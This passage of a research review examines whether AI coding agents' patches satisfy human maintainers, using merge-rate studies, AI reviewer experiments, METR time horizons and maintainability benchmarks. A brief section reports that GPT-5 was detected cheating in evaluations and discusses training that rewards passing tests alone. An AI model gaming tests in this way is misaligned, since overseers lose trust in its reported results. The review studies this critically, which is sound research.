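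If every comment that fully described the defect had counted as a rejection, Opus 5.5 at high effort would have rejected 44 of the 55 wrong patches instead of 30. This rule would also reject more correct patches, and nobody has counted how many. But the result suggests that a maintainer will learn considerably more from reading an AI reviewer's comments than from looking only at its verdict.

The reviewers may have had good reason to accept these patches. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the three reviewers, later assessed whether each issue required the behaviour that the failing test checked. It judged that 32 of the 55 issues did not, 6 did and 14 were unclear, though it may have missed the same things in both roles. The remaining 3 patches did not fail a test; the researchers had found their faults by reading the code. Opus 5.5 at high effort accepted 17 of the 32 patches whose issues did not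 require the behaviour, but only 1 of the 6 whose issues did.

Without the 32 doubtful cases, Opus 5.5 at high effort accepted 8 of 23 wrong patches, or 35%, which is better than 45% but still high. With so few patches left, the evidence that effort helps is also no longer conclusive. The doubtful cases need a maintainer's decision, as do the patches that Wang and colleagues could not classify.

After the reviews, Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 patches against written rules and relabelled 11 of them, 8 from wrong to correct and 3 from correct to wrong. Changing labels after seeing the results could favour the reviewers, but the main conclusions were the same with the original labels. Claude models did much of the analysis, including the count of named defects, which no person checked. Shen and Zhang both work on a product that uses an AI reviewer to approve code, so they had an interest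 in a better result for AI reviewers than the one they found.

Memorizing the official fixes did not make Opus 5.5's reviews better. The model could reproduce 67% of the lines in the official fixes that were not already in the issues, given only the text of the issues. Yet at high effort it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it had memorized completely, compared with 31% for issues whose fix it had memorized only in part. It may have approved patches because they resembled the memorized fix. Those issues may also have been harder to review.

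### What to compare a reviewer's findings with

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show whether a reviewer found the right problem, so benchmarks for AI reviewers usually compare the problems a reviewer reports with a list of known ones. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) uses real defects that pull requests introduced, each paired with the later change that fixed it. The strongest agent it tested found only about a third of the defects. In the Django experiment, Opus 5.5 at high effort rejected the patch and gave the tested defect as a reason for 40% of the wrong patches, a similar success rate on different code.

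A later fix is good evidence that a defect was real, but it exists only for problems that someone eventually noticed. Most benchmarks instead use the comments that human reviewers wrote at the time. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) points out that these comments are noisy and incomplete, and that they vary between reviewers. A reviewer who has found one serious fault may not bother to list the rest.

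Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026) describe GitHub's *ReviewBench* as a benchmark of representative pull requests, with reference answers from multiple sources to avoid relying on any one. A reviewer's finding matches a reference answer if it identifies the same underlying issue, even in different words. Shen and colleagues used this rule to decide whether a reviewer had named the tested defect. The reference answers are therefore particular problems in the code, and an AI reviewer could find them all without being able to tell which would stop a maintainer from merging.

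LangChain, which makes tools for building AI agents, has a separate benchmark also called ReviewBench. It measures coverage (the share of a list of known issues that a reviewer finds) and precision, which falls when the reviewer reports things that are not on the list. Low precision can mean that the reviewer invents problems or that the list is incomplete.

The Django experiment suggests that incomplete references are common. The reviewers rejected correct patches 27 times, and the experiment counted each rejection as a mistake. In 18 of those cases, the reviewer had described a real defect that was also in the official fix Django merged. The defect did not make the agent's patch worse than the human one, but a Django maintainer would probably want to know about it.

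## What happens to AI pull requests in real projects

None of the code that maintainers approved in METR's study was merged into their projects. On GitHub, by contrast, people have merged or rejected millions of pull requests from coding agents, and projects have to maintain the code they merge. Researchers can count these decisions, but they cannot control what people submit or who decides.

### Merge rates by agent

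Most counts of AI pull requests use AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests from public GitHub repositories. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced it with 456,535 pull requests that five agents had opened by 22 June 2025. Li, Zhang and Hassan searched for traces that the agents leave, such as a bot's account name, a prefix on a branch name, or a line that credits Claude as co-author. A later release, described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), has 932,791 pull requests. By the end of March 2026 the collection had grown to about 7.7 million, according to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026).

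OpenAI's Codex opened about 90% of the pull requests in the first collection, so an average over all of them mostly describes one agent. For a fairer comparison, Li and colleagues kept only repositories with at least 500 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like. They compared the 7,122 agent pull requests in those repositories with 6,628 that humans opened there in the same year. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

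| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open | Merged, as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 6,628 | 76.8% | 16.1% | 7% | 83% |
| OpenAI Codex | 2,686 | 65.3% | 21.3% | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 101 | 52.5% | 32.7% | 15% | 62% |
| Cursor | 144 | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27% | 71% |
| Devin | 2,729 | 48.9% | 48.4% | 3% | 50% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,462 | 38.2% | 32.1% | 30% | 54% |

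Humans have the highest merge rate whether or not open pull requests are counted. Codex ranks second partly because more of its work was easy. Documentation made up 21% of its pull requests, compared with 8% of the humans', and projects merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation pull requests. Without documentation, Codex's merge rate falls to about 59%, while the human rate stays at about 77%.

Merge rates are higher in a larger AIDev subset, which covers repositories with more than 100 stars. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that projects merged 71.5% of the subset's 33,596 pull requests, including 82.6% of Codex's, 53.8% of Devin's and 43.0% of Copilot's. Less popular projects seem to merge a larger share. In this subset, projects merged about 77% of the decided pull requests, whereas *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports 61% for repositories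 with at least 500 stars. Bug fixes, the work most like SWE-bench, are merged less often. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which excludes Codex, finds that projects closed 46% of agents' fixes without merging them.

Two comparisons make it unlikely that stricter projects or less skilled contributors fully explain why agents' pull requests are merged less often. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites one in which pull requests written with Claude Code had a lower merge rate than human-written ones from the same people in the same projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares changes meant to make software faster, in repositories that receive them from both agents and humans. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the humans'. Once approved, about 95% were merged in both groups, so the gap arose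 at the approval step. In one repository, crewAI, others approved 31 of 283 agent pull requests and 205 of 284 human ones.

### Who decides, and what they get to see

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the submitter also merged the change in 77.5% of agents' merged pull requests and 57.6% of humans'. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) finds no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests in the larger AIDev subset, and visible human participation in only 16%.

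In the popular repositories that Li and colleagues studied, human pull requests went without explicit review more often than agents' did (75% versus 58%). But agents' pull requests are often merged too quickly for anyone to have read much of them. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) reports that 57.7% of the merged ones were merged within six minutes of being opened. Those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge.

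Hua followed people who used Claude Code in the summer of 2026. They opened about two thirds of their pull requests in repositories they owned, and more than 90% were merged within a week. In a closer sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers did 95% of the merging themselves, and 90% of the pull requests had no approval from any other account. The table above gives Claude Code a merge rate of 52.5%. The models improved a great deal in the year between the two studies, but the difference in merge rates should not be read as progress, because the earlier study covers popular projects with outside contributors and Hua's mostly covers people accepting their own work.

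In METR's blind review, maintainers saw the agent's first attempts, unfiltered and unrepaired, and accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed the tests. A developer who works with an agent can discard or repair bad patches before submitting them. In a hypothetical case, an agent writes 100 patches, 40 of which a maintainer would accept as they stand. The developer discards 45 of the other 60, repairs 10, and submits all 55 that remain. Maintainers merge 50 of those, so the merge rate is 91% rather than 40%, even though the agent's code is no better.

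How much of this sorting stays private depends on the product. Copilot opens its pull request before it finishes the job, so its failures stay public. This also let Li and colleagues time its work from when the pull request opened. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code submit through the account of the developer who started them, as Russo notes, and that developer can drop a poor draft before anyone else sees it. Some of Codex's lead over Copilot may come from this difference rather than from better code.

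*Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged more often when humans were more involved. It measured involvement using Git, the system that stores a repository's history, which records who wrote each change and who added it to the repository. The merge rate was about 48% where the agent had done both, 64% where a human added what the agent had written, and 82% where a human appeared in both fields. The humans may have improved the code, or they may have chosen to work only on pull requests that were already promising.

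### Merged with warnings, or without a word

If maintainers paid close attention to quality when deciding what to merge, the merged code should look better than the refused code. Two studies of Python projects tested this with automatic checkers.

*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) examines 438 refactoring pull requests from AIDev. Projects merged 322 of them, or 73.5%. Of those 322, 129 added warnings from the code checker Pylint, and 27 added warnings from Bandit, which looks for security problems.

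Most of the new warnings were minor. Those from Pylint mostly concerned conventions, such as line length, and those from Bandit mostly pointed to risky habits rather than serious security holes. Many of the same changes also removed old warnings. A maintainer could reasonably merge such a change. The results were less favorable from a third program, a trained classifier that predicts whether a change improves the code in each of five respects. It predicted an improvement in 22.5% of cases on average, and in only 9.5% for modularity, meaning how cleanly the code divides into separate parts. These low rates matter because the purpose of refactoring is to improve the code's structure. However, two of the researchers read 100 of the changes that the classifier had not counted as improvements and found that many were renamings and other small edits, which may help a reader without affecting the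 classifier's score. Nearly three quarters of the pull requests came from Codex, so the study provides little evidence about other agents.

In *The Quiet Contributions*, Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) studied pull requests that received no comments, which made up 70% of the AI agents' pull requests in popular Python projects. They analysed the 4,762 that had been merged or closed. Codex opened 4,557 of these, and 95.7% of Codex's were merged. The researchers measured each project with and without the change, whether or not it was merged. About 37% of the changes made the code more complex and 3% made it simpler. Pylint's count of problems rose for 31% and fell for 10%.

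In data from Hasan and colleagues, 46.6% of Codex's refused pull requests added quality problems, compared with 29.8% of its merged ones. With thousands of cases, a difference that large is unlikely to be chance, so the researchers go slightly too far in concluding that merged and refused changes look too similar for these measures to explain the decisions. But the difference had little practical effect, since people merged about 93% of the Codex changes that added problems and 97% of those that did not, as calculated from the paper's figures.

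Merge rates can also stay about the same when the agent changes. For 19 days in June 2026, a US export control directive cut everyone off from Claude Fable 5, and most of its users went back to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Hua compared 297 of them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 throughout. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. When people already merge more than nine in ten of their own pull requests, a better model can hardly raise that share, so the result is weak evidence about the models.

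A merge shows that someone with the power to accept a change wanted it in the project at the time, possibly after correcting it. That is good evidence that the change was useful to that person. It does not show that anyone else read the code, that the code is correct, or that a project with outside reviewers would have accepted it.

### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

Some maintainers now label pull requests "AI slop", a common insult for generated content that takes seconds to make and is worth little to whoever receives it. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose searched 10,000 popular, mature repositories for pull requests with "slop" or similar terms, such as "ai spam", in their titles or labels. After removing false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories. The first dates from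 July 2024. There were only a handful a month until September 2025, and more than 300 a month from May to July 2026, when the study ended.

Projects merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests, or 0.6%. They closed nearly all the others, half of them within about six hours. A maintainer who writes "slop" on a pull request has usually already decided to refuse it, so the 0.6% is not a merge rate for AI code in general. The count of 76 repositories does not measure how common the problem is either, because it leaves out cases where maintainers closed such pull requests without using the word.

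The median flagged pull request had one commit and touched two files, the same as in a study of ordinary pull requests from before AI coding tools. Projects in that study merged about 85% of pull requests. Two thirds of the flagged ones referred to an existing issue. Contributors disclosed from the start that they had used AI in only 14% of the flagged ones.

The researchers read the discussions and recorded every reason that a maintainer gave. Their 23 kinds of reason fall roughly into three groups, with one pull request sometimes counting under several:

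| What the maintainer's reason concerned | Examples | Times recorded |
|---|---|---|
| The code itself | The fix was wrong, the build failed, the change made no sense | 316 |
| Whether the project wanted the change and could check it | Duplicate or pointless work, no sign of testing, unsuitable size | 368 |
| The contributor, the project's rules or the use of AI | Breach of an AI policy, suspicious account, no reply to questions | 477 |
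| No reason given | | 439 |

The largest group of reasons maintainers gave for refusing pull requests could apply to a patch with nothing wrong in it. In 117 cases the maintainer said only that the pull request looked AI-generated. In 12 others, maintainers refused the pull request but used some or all of its changes in another one, so they must have thought part of the code was worth keeping.

Raskin and colleagues counted 439 pull requests that maintainers refused without giving a reason, about a quarter of the total, although they write that most got no reason. Two repositories account for more than three quarters of these refusals: Hugging Face's transformers, a library for running AI models, and click, a Python tool for building command-line programs. In other repositories, maintainers usually gave a reason. The researchers suggest fatigue as one explanation for the silence, though some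 projects may have a policy of not answering.

### What reviewers want besides passing tests

Maintainers' stated reasons come after the decision, and only from pull requests they refused. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI pull requests, about what makes one worth reviewing.

Passing tests was the most common condition, but two thirds of respondents treated it as a condition for starting a review, not for finishing one. More than half also wanted a clear description of the change's purpose, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code afterwards. Only 19% said they applied the same criteria to every author. The most common reason for putting off a pull request was a vague, generic description that read as if AI had written it (65%), followed by missing tests for changed behaviour and very large changes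 that nobody had split up (51% each).

In their own words, respondents asked for evidence suited to the risk, such as steps to reproduce the bug, a test that fails before the fix and passes after it, measurements for a claimed speed-up, screenshots for a visual change, or a plan for undoing a database change. FrontierCode checks some of this automatically. But a benchmark's grader cannot check whether the contributor can explain the change, and it does not check who will be responsible for the code next year.

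A second paper on the same survey, by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked what most often convinces a reviewer that a change is ready to approve:

| | Human pull request | AI pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| The reviewer can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |

Respondents trusted tests less when an agent wrote the code. Several pointed out that the agent often writes the tests too, and that these can be shallow while making the coverage look complete. If part of a change was probably fine but they had no time to verify it, 44% would block an AI pull request until somebody resolved the doubt, compared with 19% for a human one.

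These findings are self-reported, and respondents may have exaggerated the contrast because the questionnaire asked them about human and AI pull requests side by side. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labeled as human or AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, though they accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex. In the experiment, developers saw a single revision, with no author to question and no code to maintain later, whereas much of what the survey's respondents said they cared about was ownership. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that reviewers treat AI code as differently as they report.

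### An agent that submits its own repairs

Inside a company, the contributor's reputation and the project's AI policy matter much less, and nobody is hoping to improve a public profile. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila et al., 2025) describes an agent that Meta built to respond to failing tests in its own code. The agent reads the code, writes a patch, and revises it using the results of static analysis and test runs. An engineer sees the patch only after a language model has judged whether it meets a human reviewer's standards.

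Over three months, engineers reviewed 80% of the fixes the agent produced and merged 31.5% of those they reviewed, or about a quarter of the total. That merge rate is far below the rates for Codex on GitHub, even though Meta's patches had been through more checks. The rate was probably lower because no developer had picked out the good attempts, and the engineer who received a patch had not necessarily asked for it.

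Some engineers found partly correct patches useful as a starting point for their own fix, although these unmerged patches count as failures in a merge rate. The agent ran on Meta's Llama models, which today's best models have long since overtaken, so the figures are better evidence of the effect of selection than of what an agent could now achieve at Meta.

### Standards that differ and move

Projects differ more in how they handle agents' pull requests than in how they handle people's. Russo compared how long agent and human pull requests in 280 repositories took to be merged or closed. The typical time varied between repositories for both groups, but the variance was 1.76 times as large for agents. Rejection rates also varied more between repositories for agents. Some of this may reflect the pull requests themselves, since the size of agents' pull requests also varied more between repositories.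 Either way, an agent's merge rate depends heavily on which repositories people use it in.

Standards are also changing. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Most of these policies allow AI help, but 74% require human involvement and 51% require disclosure. The same paper cites an estimate by Afroz and colleagues that the merge rate of one-time contributors is 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Raskin and colleagues note that GitHub has begun to let projects limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open, or turn pull requests off altogether.

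The merge rate could therefore fall because agents' patches are getting worse, because maintainers have more of them to read, or because the rules have tightened. It could rise because the code is better or because people have stopped looking at it. Merge decisions reflect all of these influences, not only the quality of the code. For example, the `parse_price` patch works but copies a rule the repository already has. A developer could merge it within minutes in their own personal repository. A careful maintainer elsewhere would ask for the existing helper instead, and maintainers of a project that bans AI-generated code would close the pull request without reading it.

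## What test scores say about agents' ability and its growth

Most estimates of agents' ability come from tests, not merge rates. Because maintainers would refuse roughly half of the patches that pass, a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified does not mean that an agent can resolve 60% of a project's issues on its own. METR's reviews also provide some evidence about how fast that ability is growing, but it is much weaker.

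### From success rates to time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, defines it as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a logistic curve that predicts a model's success from the logarithm of that time. One way to write the curve is

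ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, and *b* measures how quickly the odds of success fall each time the length doubles. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(a/b).

METR applied this method to the SWE-bench issues in its March 2026 study, once with the test results and once with the maintainers' decisions. It took task lengths from SWE-bench's estimates, which come in ranges. For a range of 15 minutes to an hour, it used the geometric mean, 30 minutes.

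| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR says that test scores overstate Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon roughly sevenfold. This is compatible with maintainers refusing about half of the code that passes the tests, because a time horizon can fall much further than the success rate it is calculated from.

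Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60% of half-hour issues, and maintainers would merge its patches for 30% of the same issues. If the odds of success on both measures fall by a third each time issue length doubles, the agent's horizon (the length at which it succeeds half the time) is about an hour by tests and seven minutes by merges. If the odds fall by three quarters instead, the horizons are 37 and 20 minutes.

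The ratio between the two horizons therefore depends heavily on the slope of the curve, which is hard to measure with SWE-bench because nearly all of its tasks are short. METR warns that with such a narrow range of task lengths, it had to extrapolate beyond the data to find the 50% point.

A factor of six or seven may also exaggerate the difference in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty was nearly flat across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If SWE-bench issues behave like the tasks Fithian studied, most of the range from 8 to 50 minutes lies in that flat stretch.

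The maintainers' strictness may explain more of the drop. METR describes fitting the second curve to merge decisions but does not mention dividing them by the golden baseline. If it used the raw decisions, an agent whose patches were as good as the golden ones would succeed only 68% of the time. An agent at 50% would then be having its patches accepted about three quarters as often as the human-written patches that the projects had merged.

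METR calls the difference in level its most robust finding about horizons, and the direction of that difference is hard to doubt. But the factor of seven is not reliable for estimating useful work from test-based horizons.

### Whether the gap is widening

A constant gap would matter little to someone forecasting progress, since the merge rate would rise as fast as the test score. METR fitted a straight line through each set of results and found that adjusted merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. The standard error was 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. It also changes a great deal with the data included:

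| Data | How much more slowly merge rates rose (points a year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Leading models only, adjusted | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only, adjusted | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The negative figure for scikit-learn means merge rates rose faster than test scores. "Leading models only" leaves out GPT-5, the only one of the five models that did not have the top score when it was released. Dropping GPT-5 more than halves the difference and doubles its standard error.

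Even if the 9.6 points are real, they don't show that passing patches were getting worse. The adjusted and unadjusted results together imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted merge rates by about 18. If maintainers had accepted a constant 58% of passing patches, the adjusted merge rate would have risen by about 16. On these figures, the gap in points grew because more patches passed the tests, which left more for maintainers to refuse, even though they accepted the same share or slightly more.

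The trend is even weaker when measured in time horizons. METR's 95% interval for the difference in doubling time runs from −158 months to 2 months, a range METR calls too wide to take seriously.

Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a much stronger conclusion from the same merge rates, that language models had not become better programmers for over a year. It compared a steady upward slope, a single step up around the end of 2024, and a constant rate. The post left out each model in turn, fitted each of the three to the other four models, and measured the error in predicting the missing one. The constant rate did best, with a mean squared error of 0.0100, against 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the slope.

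Readers objected that five models are too few, that three of them are from Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet line, and that the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out before a jump in quality that many programmers noticed. The objection to the Sonnets is fairly weak, since all three led the benchmark when they were released. The lack of later models is a more serious limitation. Entropic Thoughts acknowledged that later models might be better, but noted that nobody had measured their merge rates as carefully.

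In any case, the errors differ too little to support the post's conclusion. Their square roots are 10.0, 10.8 and 11.4 percentage points, so the constant's typical error was smaller than the slope's by less than 1.5 points. Chance error in a single model's merge rate is about four points before any adjustment.

The method also puts a sloping line at a disadvantage here. One of the five models dates from mid-2024, and the other four came out between February and September 2025. When the method leaves out the oldest model, it has to fit a line to seven months of data and extend it back another eight, so a small error in the slope produces a large error in the prediction for that model. A constant avoids this problem because it has no slope, but it conflicts with METR's finding that maintainers would have merged many more of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

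Merge rates may have levelled off after that step, but for seven months rather than over a year. The fitted trend would add only about 7 points to the unadjusted merge rate in seven months, which is close to the chance error of about 6 points in a difference between two models. Five models are enough to show that the gap exists, since each adds evidence of it, but too few to show whether merge rates were rising steadily, had levelled off, or were about to jump.

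### Horizons of a day or more

Test-based horizons have grown much longer since then. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled humans who tried them.

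The update also covers work that a program cannot easily score, where models are improving too, but from a lower level. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are very different from reviewing a bug fix, but they also require someone to judge the result.

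Maintainers have not reviewed the work of models at this level, and dividing 27 hours by seven doesn't reliably give their true horizon, which would be about four hours. The factor of seven came from small bug fixes, older models and tests written for one particular patch. On Fithian's analysis, difficulty rises more steeply beyond 30 minutes, so the same loss of success would shorten a long horizon by a smaller factor. But longer tasks also give an agent more opportunities to do something a maintainer would refuse.

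The 27 hours is uncertain. Few people have the time to attempt a task that long, and as of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more. The other times were estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so how fast the horizons grow on METR's tasks is much better established than how long they are.

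The time horizon also depends on who is timed. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's testers were mostly skilled people new to the task. On issues from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times as fast as the testers. A maintainer deciding whether to delegate an issue would compare the agent with someone who already knows the project. Witkin also notes that in METR's original results, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which METR considers closer to real work.

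AI companies' internal figures suggest that everyday work remains harder than benchmarks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that take humans two to four hours. Results vary widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports from the same data that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

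*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with METR's at a success rate of 80%. For models of similar ability, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. But Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capability, and some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible for anyone. The comparison is a reason to be cautious about reading "27 hours" as 27 hours of ordinary work, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from grading by tests.

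### Whether developers work faster

A developer who uses an agent cares less about whether the patch passes the tests than about how long the whole job takes. In a trial that ran from February to June 2025, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools (95% interval 2% to 39% longer), although the best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. This slowdown helped prompt METR's August 2025 pilot.

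The repairs that passing patches need could turn a time saving into a slowdown. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, instructing an agent and reading its patch takes 20 minutes, and the patch passes the tests half the time. If passing patches were ready to merge and the developer did the job by hand when a patch failed, the average job would take 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 minutes. If each passing patch needs another 26 minutes of work, as in the pilot, the average rises to 63 minutes, which is longer than doing the job by hand. The example is invented, and METR did not test whether repairs caused the slowdown.

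METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first. The developers chose their own tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The returning developers were 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a substantial benefit.

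These estimates are probably too low, because developers had become less willing to work without AI. METR (2026) explained in February that more developers were refusing to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also held back some tasks they did not want to do without it, presumably the ones where it would have helped most. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made both problems worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

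Some participants also told METR that the code they produced with AI differed in quality, or in how much documentation and testing it had. A trial that measures only time would miss a loss of quality, as a test suite does. METR concluded that its data were a poor guide to the real effect and began redesigning the study. It thought AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier.

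One of the designs METR was considering gives everyone the same task, so that participants cannot hold back the tasks AI would help with most. METR published a pilot of this design in November, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that trains a model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that newer models help more on that kind of task. But the result was the script's running time, which a program can measure, so the pilot does not show whether a maintainer would want the code.

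Estimates based on the volume of code depend even more on its quality. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, a conclusion that others at METR dispute. The calculation assumes that code is as good and as concise as it used to be. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same work, the eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in work done.

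### Training on what a program can check

Reinforcement learning could plausibly widen the gap. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the high-scoring attempts become more likely. If the program only runs tests, the `parse_price` patch that calls the existing helper and the one that copies its rule get the same reward, so training does not favour the better patch. It could even favour the worse one if needless checks and extra code make an agent slightly more likely to pass.

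A patch that passes the tests by cheating also earns the full reward. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of the model cheating in evaluations. One would expect this from a model rewarded for passing tests, but it does not show that those rewards caused the cheating. Cheating is also a different problem from writing clumsy code.

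Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which is harder to apply where success is poorly defined. Models lag in those areas, but they might have lagged there anyway, because such tasks are also hard for people to learn and teach.

The maintainers' reviews provide little support for a widening gap between passing tests and being fit to merge. GPT-5's weaker code quality fits the theory, but the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality. AI companies can also reward quality in training, for example by having another model grade the code. A proper test would be to train two copies of one model, rewarding one only for passing tests and the other for quality as well, and have maintainers review patches from both. METR's five models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the rewards.

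### Testing the code again after it has changed

Quality problems such as a duplicated rule do most of their harm when the code changes. A benchmark could therefore measure maintainability without asking for anyone's opinion, by checking whether code still passes tests as an agent keeps working on it.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 100 such tasks from 68 Python repositories. Each task starts from an old version of a project, and the goal is to reach a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits away. An "architect" agent looks at the tests that the current code fails and writes up to five requirements. A "programmer" agent then changes the code, working from those requirements and not directly from the failing tests. The cycle repeats up to 20 times. A later release has 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

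After each round *i*, the code gets a score *aᵢ*: the share of the distance to the target, counted in passing tests, that the agents have covered. The score is negative if the code passes fewer tests than at the start. The overall result, EvoScore, is a weighted average:

e = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

With γ above 1, later rounds count for more. Suppose the old code passes 80 tests, the target code passes 100, and the agents' code passes 90, 85 and 100 after three successive rounds. The round scores are 0.5, 0.25 and 1, which give an EvoScore of 0.58 with γ = 1 and 0.71 with γ = 2.

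Chen and colleagues tested 20 models, and each company's newer models always scored higher than its older ones, with the largest gains among those released in 2026. But most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without ever breaking a test that had passed before. Only two, both Claude Opus models, did so on more than half.

On tasks the agents solved, 15 of the 20 models wrote code that scored better than the human code on Pylint, which mostly checks surface conventions. All 20 scored worse on a maintainability index that accounts for how complicated the logic is. This matches the idea that models learn explicit rules more easily than good structure.

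EvoScore is a doubtful measure of maintainability, though. It counts only passing tests, so a more capable agent can score well with badly organized code if it can work around the poor organization. The agents also start from a project that humans designed.

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) make the second objection to benchmarks of this kind, that an agent never has to build on its own early design. In each of their 36 problems, the agent starts with no code and extends its program at successive checkpoints, 196 in total. In one, it writes a program that searches Python files, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. The instructions describe only what the program should do, and the agent never sees the tests. An agent that designs the whole program around Python at the first checkpoint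 will have to rewrite much of it later.

The researchers measured the code's structure separately from its correctness, using verbosity and erosion. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that comes from functions with more than ten independent paths through them, where a function's complexity is its number of paths multiplied by the square root of its length in lines.

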